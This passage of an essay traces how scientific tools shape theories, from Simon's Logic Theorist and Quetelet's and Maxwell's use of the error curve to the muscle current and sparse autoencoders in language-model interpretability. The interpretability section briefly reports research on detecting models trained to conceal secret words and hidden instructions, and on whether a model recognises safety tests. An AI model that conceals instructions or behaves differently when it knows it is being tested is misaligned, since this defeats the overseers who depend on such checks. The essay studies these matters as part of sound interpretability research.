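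Philosophers don't fit the thesis well. Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s, which compared the mind to software and the brain to hardware, quickly became influential among philosophers, though probably few of them were programming computers. Gigerenzer and Sturm mention Putnam to show that the analogy was available to psychologists, who still ignored it. They attribute the difference to Putnam's argument being abstract and concerning only the general relation between mind and body. This is reasonable, but it limits the claim about acceptance. People may need to know a tool before they will work with a detailed theory based on it, but not before they accept the general picture.

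Simon, who had lived through the slow acceptance, found the explanation for it "convincing". He had given a similar one in 1979, blaming psychologists' unfamiliarity with computers and the shortage of suitable machines.

### Simon's own account

Simon also accepted much of what Gigerenzer and Goldstein wrote about the origin of the idea, and called the computer "the crucial new thing that enabled the cognitive revolution". His agreement is some evidence for their account, because it fit poorly with his own published view of discovery. He and his colleagues had written programs such as BACON, which rediscovered Kepler's and Ohm's laws by searching data for regularities, but this idea had started with a machine rather than with data.

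But he thought they had made the case "a bit too one-sided". He argued that the computer could suggest a theory of the mind only to people who were already wondering how to describe human beings as information processors. He pointed to studies of decision-making in organisations at his university, and to a large experiment at RAND on an Air Force early-warning station. He expected that without these "we would have been just as blind as the engineers and mathematicians". He wrote that the idea of thinking as information processing had suggested this use of the computer, and the computer had then made the idea tangible.

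Simon's best evidence was a comparison with John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two other founders of artificial intelligence. They also thought of using computers to model symbolic processes, but according to Simon they started from formal logic and had no glimpse of heuristic search. Newell had studied with George Pólya, a mathematician who worked on rules of thumb for solving problems. Simon had noticed years earlier, in the recreation department of his native Milwaukee, that managers set budgets by adjusting last year's figures rather than working out the best possible ones. People with access to the same kind of machine came up with different theories, and the difference seems to have come from their earlier work. In *Defining the Computer*, Heyck (2008) also gives organisations a large role, saying that Simon thought computers, organisations and minds were alike because all three were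 essentially organisms and bureaucracies.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein replied that they agreed with Simon. They wrote that what matters is how tools, data and theories become entangled, in something more like a spiral than a straight line, and not which came first. This concedes more than they seem to notice, since their argument relies on the tool having come first. They still said that a tool, rather than data, had inspired the theory. Simon could accept that and still be right, because his objection was about the ideas he and Newell had before they had a computer.

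An earlier interview, which Gigerenzer and Sturm quote, suggests a way to reconcile the two accounts. Simon said he used to picture the mind as taking premises and processing them into conclusions. He said this picture began to turn into one in which the mind took in a program and data and produced an output. If his memory was accurate, he already had a vague version of the idea, and the computer made it specific.

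The two sides also disagreed about how much had changed. Newell, Shaw and Simon spent several pages of their 1958 paper comparing the Logic Theorist's methods with older concepts such as insight. Gigerenzer and Sturm see little resemblance and note that authors often gain by playing down how new their ideas are. Simon insisted that the emphasis on continuity "was not a ploy", and cited the German psychologists Otto Selz and Karl Duncker as predecessors. Gigerenzer and Goldstein attribute his insistence to his belief that psychology makes steady progress. That belief may explain why he cared about continuity, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

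Documents can settle part of this dispute, such as when Simon learned to program and what he and Newell first built the Logic Theorist to do. They also show that knowing computers was not enough to produce the theory. John von Neumann compared the computer's hardware with the nervous system, and Alan Turing asked whether machines could think, but neither proposed a theory of the mind as a program. No document can show what Simon would have thought if he had never used a computer. He was the best witness on that point, but he was recalling events from forty years earlier and had an interest in how people divided the credit among him, his machine and his rivals.

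A resemblance between two projects is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. The trial run with Simon's family, in which each person did one small part of a computation, looks like a copy of Prony's workshop. Simon knew about Prony, since he and Newell had written about him in a passage that Conversable Economist's *How Adam Smith's Idea of the Division of Labor Led to the* (2019) reproduces. Yet he told Gigerenzer and Goldstein in a letter that he had never thought about the parallel and was "delighted" by it. Perhaps he had forgotten, but anyone testing a long computation without a machine would probably divide it among people. Without the letter, a historian could easily have taken the trial run as evidence of Prony's influence.

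### When a tool supplies its own evidence

The Logic Theorist illustrates the circle that Gigerenzer and Sturm warn about, in which a tool inspires a theory and then helps supply the evidence for it. Newell and Simon used computers to manipulate symbols, and came to think that people solve problems by manipulating symbols. They then wrote this theory as a program. At this stage, they could test it without observing people solve problems. They ran the program and called this an experiment, although the only "subject" was the Logic Theorist and the data were the intermediate results that the computer printed. When the program found a proof, they counted this in favour of the theory, because it showed that the processes they described were enough to find one.

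Running the program was still a real test, because it could have failed. Its success was evidence against the view that proving theorems takes more than rules and symbols. But it tested only whether these processes can prove theorems, and a program that worked nothing like a person could also have passed. The circle is harmful when researchers take a result like this as evidence about how people think, because they would have got the same result whether or not people think that way.

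Chess programs later showed that performance can be a very misleading test of a theory of the mind. Simon and his colleagues interviewed expert players and wrote their heuristics into programs, which didn't play very well. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov said he looked only four or five moves ahead. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said "we play chess through sheer speed of calculation". Judged only by how well it played, Deep Blue would be a better theory of human chess than Simon's programs.

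Newell and Simon also had a stronger test, which was to ask people to think aloud while solving problems and compare what they said with the program's steps. This can provide evidence independent of the program, because a person may do things in a different order or do something the program can't. The method was also older than the computer. Duncker had used it to study problem solving and had concluded that people reformulate a problem several times until they reach a final "aha" moment, which doesn't obviously describe a running program. But the evidence is only as independent as the way researchers handle the recordings. If they sort what a person says into the program's categories and set aside whatever doesn't fit, the program shapes the evidence used to test it. They also can't check their conclusions against a known answer, because nobody knows independently how a person proves a theorem,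 whereas researchers who study neural networks can sometimes test their tools on a network whose workings they already know.

A psychologist can also pick out an assumption that came from the tool and test it directly on people. EPAM implies that someone who studies for twice as long will learn about twice as much, which can be checked by timing people as they learn a list of words. Sotaro Kita, who studied spontaneous gestures and Japanese, and Stephen Levinson, who worked on the Mayan language Tzeltal, did something similar when they criticized Levelt's model for treating its components as isolated.

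Not every argument that looks circular is bad for that reason. *The Problem of Circularity in Evidence, Argument, and Explanation* (2011) re-examines several alleged cases of circularity in psychology, including one that Gigerenzer had pointed out, and examines whether circularity is really the problem. For the Logic Theorist's proofs, "circular" may be too strong. The test was sound but addressed a different question from Newell and Simon's, and they had to study human subjects to answer theirs.

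## The error curve and electrical instruments in physics and physiology

Scientists outside psychology have also turned tools into theories. The bell curve began as a way of handling measurement errors in astronomy, and physicists now use it to describe the velocities of molecules in air. In physiology, an instrument for detecting electric currents led researchers to believe, wrongly, that uninjured muscles carry a current at rest. Later scientists found ways to test both ideas without relying on the tools they came from. Newell and Simon found this much harder to do for ideas about the mind.

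### From errors to the average man

An astronomer who measures a star's position many times gets slightly different results. Small errors are more common than large ones, so a plot of the results forms a bell curve around the true position. Mathematicians worked out the formula for this curve so that astronomers and surveyors could estimate the true value from what Francis Galton, in *Hereditary Genius*, called "a mass of slightly discordant measures of the same fact". The spread came from the measuring rather than from the star, and astronomers could use it to judge how far to trust their average.

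Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer, applied the error curve to people. He wanted a physics of society to match Laplace's physics of the heavens, and the historian Theodore Porter (1985), in *The Mathematics of Society*, writes that he "aspired to nothing less than imitation". Around 1828 Quetelet saw the first volumes of French judicial statistics and was surprised that the number of crimes of each kind hardly changed from year to year, even though nobody could explain why a particular person had committed a crime. He concluded that to understand a society one should ignore individuals and study the "average man". According to Porter (1986), in *Numero y diversidad*, Quetelet thought the average man more real than any actual man. He took the average man to be the type and actual people's differences from him to be errors, so he described them with the error curve. Galton summarized Quetelet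 as treating differences in height as "Errors made by Nature".

The formula was the same, but the spread now meant something else. Armatte (2010), in *Statut de la Dispersion*, identifies the important step as the move from many observations of one object to observations of many individuals. A better telescope brings astronomers' measurements of a star closer together, but a better tape measure leaves the heights of an army's soldiers as spread out as before, because soldiers really do differ in height. Quetelet had kept the astronomers' habit of treating the average as the truth and everything else as a mistake. The formula doesn't require that interpretation, so his use of it is a fairly clear case of a tool shaping a theory.

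It was also contested. According to Porter, the best-known objection was Antoine-Augustin Cournot's in 1843. Cournot doubted that the averages of different measurements would fit together in one body. Averaging the corresponding sides of two right-angled triangles, one with sides of 3, 4 and 5 and the other with sides of 5, 12 and 13, gives a triangle with sides of 4, 8 and 9, which isn't right-angled. Similarly, a man who is average in every measurement might be impossible. The German statistician G. F. Knapp went further and denied that the theory of errors applied to society at all. He argued that the differences between individuals are real, so there is no "true" value underneath them.

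In 1879 Wilhelm Lexis devised a numerical test of part of the dispute. The historian Henry Thomas Buckle had treated the steady totals of crimes and suicides as evidence that necessity rules human affairs. Lexis asked how steady the totals would be if each event were independent and had a fixed probability. In a country with about 2,500 suicides a year, chance alone should typically move the total by about 50 (the square root of 2,500). Lexis argued that Buckle's claim required totals steadier than this. The real figures for crime, suicide and marriage were less steady, so the underlying probabilities must have been changing too. Lexis found only one series as steady as independent chance events would be, the ratio of boys to girls at birth.

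Galton kept the error curve but stopped treating the spread as error. In *Natural Inheritance* he complained that the mathematicians' vocabulary of error was "cumbrous and out of place" in the study of heredity. He compared statisticians who cared only about averages to a man from a flat English county who wanted to throw Switzerland's mountains into its lakes to get rid of two nuisances at once. Galton wanted to breed exceptional people, so he needed to know where variation came from. He sent people pea seeds to grow, measured the offspring, and separated the variation that came from the parents from the variation that appeared even when the parents were alike. This work led him to correlation, which Brunswik later turned into a model of perception.

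Galton found that the error curve closely fitted people's heights, and he relied on this fit in his work on heredity. But Quetelet's interpretation of the curve failed, and it is hard to see what could have confirmed it. Astronomers can check an average against a better measurement of the same star, but nobody can measure Quetelet's human "type" except by averaging people.

### Maxwell's gas molecules

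Physicists who explained heat as the motion of molecules had assumed that all the molecules in a gas at a given temperature move at the same speed. In 1860, James Clerk Maxwell argued that collisions must produce a range of speeds. University of Maryland's *New Foundations Laid by Maxwell and Boltzmann* describes his formula for this range as borrowed from the social sciences. He probably found it in *On the Theory of Probabilities*, the astronomer John Herschel's 1850 review, for general readers, of Quetelet's book on probability. According to The Information Philosopher's *John Herschel*, the historian C. C. Gillispie suggested that Maxwell used the review. This has not been established, but Maxwell's argument is very similar to Herschel's.

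Herschel imagined someone dropping a ball and trying to hit a mark on the ground. He assumed that how far the ball misses to the left or right is independent of how far it misses forwards or backwards, and that misses of the same size are equally likely in every direction. If f(x) is the probability of missing by x in one direction, the two assumptions together require

f(x) × f(y) = g(x² + y²)

where g is some function of the distance from the mark alone. Multiplying the probabilities has to correspond to adding the squares, and exponential functions have this property. The only sensible solution is the bell curve, f(x) = A·e^(−x²/a²), in which a sets the width and A makes the probabilities add up to one.

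Maxwell made the same argument about a molecule's velocity in three perpendicular directions and concluded that the velocity in any one direction follows a bell curve. Speed, which is the same whatever the direction, follows a lopsided curve in which the share of molecules with speed c is proportional to c²·e^(−c²/a²). The width a grows with temperature and is smaller for heavier molecules.

By this point the spread had nothing to do with error. No one is aiming the molecules at an average speed, so a fast molecule isn't a bad attempt at a normal one. In fact the average velocity in any direction is zero if the gas isn't flowing, and everything interesting is in the spread:

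| | What varies | What the average is | What the spread is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomers | Measurements of one star | The best estimate of its position | Error |
| Quetelet | People | The type | Deviation from the type |
| Maxwell | Velocities of molecules in one direction | Zero in a still gas | A property of the gas, which increases with temperature |

In *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences?*, Gigerenzer (2024) presents this as a single route of discovery from astronomy through society to physics. On this account, Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann reasoned that molecules might be like Quetelet's people, unpredictable individually but predictable in large numbers. Porter also describes them as arguing by analogy with social science. But if Gillispie is right, Maxwell took a proof about errors from Herschel's review. In that case, Quetelet's statistics may have shown him that disorderly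 individuals can add up to an orderly whole, while the mathematics came more or less directly from the astronomers' tool.

An analogy with people doesn't justify a claim about molecules, and Maxwell's first derivation assumed that a molecule's velocity in one direction is independent of its velocity in another, which isn't obvious. He later derived the curve without relying on either, from the requirement that collisions leave it unchanged. According to University of Arkansas' *The Maxwell velocity distribution*, he treated the molecules as rigid spheres that obey Newton's laws, wrote this requirement as an equation, and found that a bell curve solves it. Gyenis, in *Maxwell and the normal distribution*, argues that collisions were already crucial to Maxwell's reasoning in 1860, contrary to the usual view.

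Maxwell's theory also made a surprising prediction that physicists could check: a gas's viscosity, its internal friction, hardly depends on its density. His own experiments in the 1860s confirmed this. Those experiments were good evidence for colliding molecules but not for the error curve, since the same result follows if every molecule has the same speed. Physicists first tested the curve directly in the twentieth century, when they let atoms escape from an oven, sorted them by speed with rotating slots, and found the spread of speeds that Maxwell's formula predicts.

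### The muscle current

The physiology case comes from the historian Timothy Lenoir's *Models and instruments in the development of electrophysiology, 1845-1912* (1986). Gigerenzer cites it for the claim that instruments for recording electric currents promoted the concepts of "muscle current" and "nerve current". *Figuring out what is happening* (Bechtel and Vagnino, 2022) follows the experiments in detail.

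In the 1780s Luigi Galvani found that a dead frog's leg would twitch when he connected the nerve to the outside of the muscle. He concluded that muscles store electricity. He used the leg itself as his detector, and he based his explanation on a piece of laboratory equipment. He suggested that a muscle was a collection of Leyden jars, which are glass jars that hold opposite charges on metal foil inside and outside the glass.

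Later researchers had the galvanometer, a magnetised needle inside a coil of wire. The needle swings when a current flows through the coil, and its position gives the current's strength and direction. Leopoldo Nobili used 72 turns of wire to detect a current in frogs. Emil du Bois-Reymond, in Berlin, used 4,650 turns for muscles and 24,160 for nerves. The needle stayed still when both cut ends of a muscle touched the instrument's contacts, but it swung when one contact touched a cut end and the other touched the muscle's side. He concluded that a current flows in muscles and nerves even at rest.

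A galvanometer responds only to charge moving through its coil. A resting muscle cell has a steady voltage between its inside and its outside, but this voltage can't be detected from the outside of an undamaged muscle. Cutting the muscle gives access to the inside, and then a current flows. Du Bois-Reymond measured a current, so he described what was in the muscle as a current. The instrument influenced his theory more loosely than in the psychological cases, because he never compared a muscle to a galvanometer. He pictured the muscle as rows of tiny electrical molecules, though, and built a model from zinc strips soldered to copper tubing, which was in effect a battery. The model seemed to reproduce his findings, but he distrusted it.

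The needle was also too slow to follow a single contraction. Du Bois-Reymond solved this by shocking a muscle so rapidly that it stayed contracted, and he saw the needle swing back past zero. He called this the "negative variation"; it was an early observation of the nerve impulse. To find out whether the change was continuous, he connected a second frog's leg to the circuit, since a leg twitches at each change in current. It went into spasm too, so the current was changing many times in quick succession. He still couldn't tell how large each change was, and drew four possibilities, from a slight dip to a complete reversal.

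In 1850, a commission of the French Academy of Sciences asked du Bois-Reymond how he knew that his cuts had no influence. He also had an awkward result of his own to explain. *Emil du Bois-Reymond vs Ludimar Hermann* (Finkelstein, 2006) describes a cold day in October 1843 when he invited a colleague to see the frog current and the needle didn't move. He decided that a thin layer on the muscle's surface opposed the current, that cold strengthened this layer, and that injury destroyed it.

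He tested the alternatives to this explanation thoroughly, even though it looks like an excuse. To rule out a reaction with the metal of his scalpel, he cut muscles with his teeth and with a buffalo-horn letter opener. He also checked whether fluid from injured tissue could produce the current. It could, but only after several minutes, whereas a cut produced the current at once. It was reasonable to infer that the cut revealed an existing current. His more sensitive galvanometers couldn't settle the matter, because they measured the current after a cut more precisely but didn't show what was there before.

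His former student Ludimar Hermann found that the more carefully he prepared a muscle, the weaker its current became. He then built an instrument with a falling block that injured the muscle and, a moment later, briefly connected it to the galvanometer. He varied the delay by changing how far the block fell between the two events. In a fresh muscle, the current was stronger after a longer delay, but in a muscle he had injured beforehand, it was at full strength whatever the delay. So the current developed after the injury, and Hermann renamed it the "injury current".

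### From a current to a voltage

Hermann was right about the current but wrong to think that an uninjured muscle had no electrical difference at all. In 1902 Julius Bernstein, who had worked in du Bois-Reymond's laboratory, proposed that what exists before the injury is a voltage. He got the idea from the chemistry of solutions. If a membrane lets some ions (charged particles) through and holds others back, opposite charges build up on its two sides. Walther Nernst had given a formula for the size of the voltage:

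V = (RT / zF) · ln(concentration inside / concentration outside)

where T is the absolute temperature, z is the ion's charge, and R and F are physical constants. Bernstein thought the ion was potassium, which is much more concentrated inside muscles than outside. The formula implies that the voltage, and so the injury current it drives, should rise in a straight line with temperature. Bernstein warmed muscles from −2 to 36 °C and found that the current did. The prediction came from chemistry rather than from anything a galvanometer had suggested, so it was a fairly independent test. It didn't single out potassium, however, since the formula has the same dependence on temperature for any ion.

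Bernstein's membrane, with opposite charges on either side of a thin barrier, is more like Galvani's Leyden jar than like du Bois-Reymond's current. The analogy with the jar, an old piece of equipment, was closer to the truth than a concept researchers had taken from a much more precise instrument.

The new theory led Bernstein to drop one of his own earlier results. In the 1860s he built a device that connected the galvanometer for an instant at a chosen time after a shock, which let him trace the negative variation even though the needle was slow. He found that it travelled along a nerve at about 29 metres a second, close to the 27 that Hermann Helmholtz had measured for the nerve impulse by a different method, and concluded that the two were the same. His graph also showed the signal going past zero and reversing. He doubted the reversal because he couldn't find it in muscle and suspected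 that he had used too strong a shock. His 1902 theory then ruled it out, since potassium alone could bring the voltage down to zero but no further. His 1912 drawing of the signal showed it stopping at zero.

Other physiologists forgot the reversal too, until Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley put an electrode inside a squid's giant nerve fibre and measured the voltage across the membrane directly. The voltage went about 40 millivolts past zero. Hodgkin then read a paper by Ernest Overton, published in the same volume as Bernstein's theory, which reported that muscles don't contract without sodium in the fluid around them. He and Huxley later explained the impulse by the movement of several kinds of ion.

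Whether these concepts survived depended on later work, not on where they came from. Maxwell's curve lasted because physicists could derive it from collisions and then measure the speeds. Physiologists abandoned the muscle current when Hermann and Bernstein found ways to test it without taking the galvanometer's reading at face value, and correcting Bernstein required another new instrument. Well before that correction, some physiologists had drawn a practical conclusion. In 1900 Wedensky, quoted in Volmar's *Listening to the Body Electric* (2010), advised anyone studying a complicated process in a nerve to use a muscle, a telephone and a galvanometer, because each was reliable only under certain conditions.

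## Sparse autoencoders, AI translators and what counts as a model's thought

Researchers who study language models can take measurements far more easily than the physiologists could, because they can record every number a model computes. But nobody can tell what the numbers mean by looking at them. One activation in Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, is a list of 4,096 numbers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so labelling them one at a time explains little. Around 2023, many researchers turned to the sparse autoencoder to break activations into meaningful parts. They soon routinely described what a model represents in terms of the autoencoder's output, but within about two years some of them had shown that the output wasn't reliable enough for this.

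### How a sparse autoencoder works

An activation made of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and an activation made of 4,096 numbers is an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The method relies on the assumption that each concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that an activation is the sum of a few arrows, one for each active concept. Most concepts are irrelevant to most passages, so a model could represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

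A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation a into a much longer list z, with one entry for each item in a dictionary and zeros nearly everywhere. Its decoder multiplies each item's direction by its entry in z and adds up the results to make a copy of a. Researchers train the two parts together to minimise

‖a − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

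where D holds the dictionary's directions. The first term is the error in the copy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this term keeps the encoder from producing sparse lists that have little to do with the activation. The second term charges for active items, and λ sets the price. In a popular variant called TopK, the encoder simply keeps the k largest entries.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). Three units of (1, 0) plus four of (0, 1) reproduce it exactly, with a sparsity penalty of 7λ. Five units of (0.6, 0.8) also reproduce it exactly, but with a penalty of only 5λ, so training favours the single direction. If the model was combining two concepts, the dictionary has merged them. More generally, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, if two features always occur together, no method that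 only learns to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Training an autoencoder produces a dictionary of directions but doesn't label them. Some dictionaries have 131,000 items, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers show a language model passages in which an item was active and ask what they have in common. To score the label, they have a language model use it to predict where else the item is active. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a stricter test, in which a language model would use the labels to work out how active each item should be, and researchers would put these values back into the original model. If all the labels were good enough, the original model's behaviour would barely change. This is a hard test to pass, because even the autoencoder's own copies of the model's activity are imperfect.

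### The order of events

The idea that concepts are directions is older than sparse autoencoders. By 2013 researchers had found that in some systems that represent words as lists of numbers, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". The mathematics of sparse dictionaries is older still. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who showed in the 1990s that sparse coding could explain how certain cells in the visual cortex respond.

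In 2022 researchers at Anthropic studied superposition in small networks and hoped for a way to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model" (quoted in Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). Cunningham and colleagues were among the first to apply sparse autoencoders to language models, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and in 2024 other researchers scaled them up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

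The tool therefore can't have suggested the theory of directions, but it did change the meaning of "feature". In 2022 a feature was something researchers supposed a model had, and nobody could list the features of a large model. Autoencoders gave researchers thousands of items to browse, each with an English label, and they called these items features too, as well as whatever the model itself represents. "The model has a feature for sarcasm" could now mean only that an autoencoder had returned an item with that label. The word was already common in machine learning, but it had not referred to anything so easy to count. Some researchers keep the two meanings apart. Heap and colleagues call a unit of the autoencoder a "latent", and Paulo and Belrose put quotation marks around "truly used" when they write about the features the model itself uses.

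### Testing the dictionaries

If a dictionary lists the concepts in a model, building it a second time should give much the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 32,768 items, on one layer of a small open model called Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, and differed only in the seed, which fixes the random numbers that training starts from. They then used an algorithm to pair items across the two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted an item as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, and if the two directions were within about 45 degrees of each other in both comparisons. This standard is fairly demanding, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to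 perpendicular.

Only 42 per cent of the items passed. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 items, 30 per cent passed. Many of the items that failed were still meaningful. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to short strings of letters inside longer words, often in foreign languages.

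Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. This counts against the defence that a model has far more concepts than any dictionary has room for and each run picks up a different sample, because larger dictionaries would then cover more of the full list and overlap more. A better defence is that longer training increased the overlap, so some of the items may have been unfinished. Autoencoders with the penalty in the formula above were also more stable than TopK ones, and earlier researchers had found more than 90 per cent agreement using smaller dictionaries of that kind. Still, an overlap of 30 per cent is too low for a dictionary to count as an inventory of the model's concepts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the space. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise argues that an autoencoder's functional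 behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

Heap and colleagues tried the tool on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and replaced these parameters with random ones. They trained autoencoders on both the randomized models and the originals, and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 items from each. To score a label, they gave Llama passages with some words marked and asked whether the marked words were the ones that had activated the item. In the larger models, labels from the random networks scored about as well as labels from the trained ones. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced every word with fresh random numbers each time it appeared.

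A random network can still pass on patterns in its input. If an item responds only to a rare word such as "serendipitous", a language model can label it perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that items from random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful of words at every depth of the network, while items from the later layers of trained models were less tied to particular words. The trained models' dictionaries therefore contained something extra that the usual score couldn't detect. Other researchers had found that, on chess games, autoencoders extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones.

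Heap and colleagues originally called their paper "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still cites it under that title. They later changed the title to blame the metrics, which seems fairer. Scoring was also the part of the method that depended most on AI. One language model wrote the labels and was then tested on them, and it could do both well even if the labels named nothing the network had learned.

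*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) examined what each autoencoder design can find. An item is active in some region of activation space and inactive elsewhere, and the encoder's design determines what shapes these regions can have. An item can match a concept neatly only if the model arranges that concept in a region of a suitable shape. In experiments on toy data and real models, autoencoders failed to recover concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. Changing the design could reveal some concepts and hide others.

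Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways a dictionary can represent a curve like this. It can use a group of directions that together contain the whole curve, or it can mark a number of points along it. Either way, a researcher who reads the dictionary's items one at a time could easily see a few separate features and miss the circle. A researcher whose tool returns directions will find that a model's concepts are directions, so this finding is poor evidence for the theory that they are.

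### Practical tasks and a change of course

Dictionaries that are arbitrary in some respects could still be useful. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from practical tasks. One task was to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including types of request that were missing from the training examples. Classifiers built on an autoencoder's items did worse than a linear probe, an older and much simpler tool that looks for one direction separating harmful examples from harmless ones. The probe also treats a concept as a direction, so this result is evidence against the dictionaries but not against the original hypothesis.

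Neel Nanda's team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced a wider move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards problems on which they could measure progress. In a talk explaining the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example of influential work was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests as tests. The team measures its progress on proxy tasks. This is a sensible response to a tool that looked good on its own metrics, but proxies can mislead in the same way.

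People who still use sparse autoencoders tend to defend them for a narrower purpose. In a 2025 paper cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Kenny Peng and colleagues argue for using them to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. This fits DeepMind's results, because anyone who wants to catch harmful requests already knows what to look for and can train a probe. Anthropic also still uses sparse autoencoders regularly. Kevin Der and colleagues called them "a valuable tool" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026).

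Sparse autoencoders only partly show the signs Gigerenzer looked for. Researchers came to treat labelled features and the passages that activate them as data and published them routinely, and the tool's geometry reappeared in their findings. But the central idea came before the tool, and it's hard to name an older question that researchers dropped because of it. The tool's influence is clearest in researchers' vocabulary, though they chose the tool themselves. Language models made the labelling affordable, but they also made the scores look better than they should have.

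The critics were insiders in sparse autoencoder research. Cunningham and colleagues had thanked Nora Belrose and Arthur Conmy for discussions about their experiments. Belrose later co-wrote the paper on seeds, and Conmy helped write DeepMind's announcement of its change of plan. Lee Sharkey, one of Cunningham's co-authors, was the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which discusses the limits of sparse dictionaries. Its authors come from more than a dozen organisations, including Anthropic and DeepMind.

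Physiologists took decades to understand the muscle current. Interpretability researchers were quicker, partly because their experiments were much easier to set up. They could retrain the tool from a new random seed, or run it on an untrained network and look at the results.

### Models that describe activations in English

Researchers who use a dictionary have to interpret thousands of labels. Newer tools skip this step by having a language model turn activations into sentences.

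In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle starts as a copy of that model. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders, where the researchers add the other model's activations to the oracle's own. They trained the oracles on about a million questions with known answers. Some were about instructions the other model had received, such as what tone to take. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest were about which words came just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

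They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The gap was smaller for models concealing hidden instructions, at 59 per cent to 52. The oracles hadn't been trained on examples from models like these, so they had learned something fairly general. A much cruder trick, having the secret-keeping model complete a user's message beginning "The secret is", also worked well. The oracles matched or beat methods like this, which don't look inside the model, on two of the three kinds of secret.

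An oracle receives a question as well as an activation, so a plausible answer may be a guess based on the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained simple oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the oracles' scores by 10 per cent. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, the oracle confidently gave an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also finds that the confidence some oracles express in words barely indicates whether they are right.

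The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, does away with the question. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation ĥ. The researchers train both copies to make ĥ as close to h as possible, and report the fraction of variance explained:

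1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Anthropic's versions reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The design is the same as before, with English in place of the dictionary.

The formula does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the text became gibberish while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, asked it what a language model reading them must be "thinking about", and trained both copies on its guesses before the main training began. Their prompt asked for the "most important features", so it may have brought a term associated with the older tool into the new tool's training, though "features" is also an ordinary English word. The guesses were written as short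 paragraphs under topic headings, and this style persisted through the main training. The researchers write that this step "inevitably introduces unknown biases".

### How far to trust the descriptions

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for the general public, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". It explains that nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes, so the researchers count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on how much this operational definition leaves out.

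The experimenters trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one they used Claude's ordinary guesses about the text. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement false. Afterwards they had a newer Claude model judge how many of the claims in the descriptions were true of the text:

| Claude's starting guesses | Variance explained before main training | Variance explained after | True claims before main training | True claims after |
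|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two ended up with almost equal scores on the official measure. The experimenters suspect that a few true fragments carry most of the information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when it made up everything else, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word still reached 0.67. Training did remove some irrelevant material. When the experimenters added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every guess, it disappeared within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies doesn't help tell activations apart.

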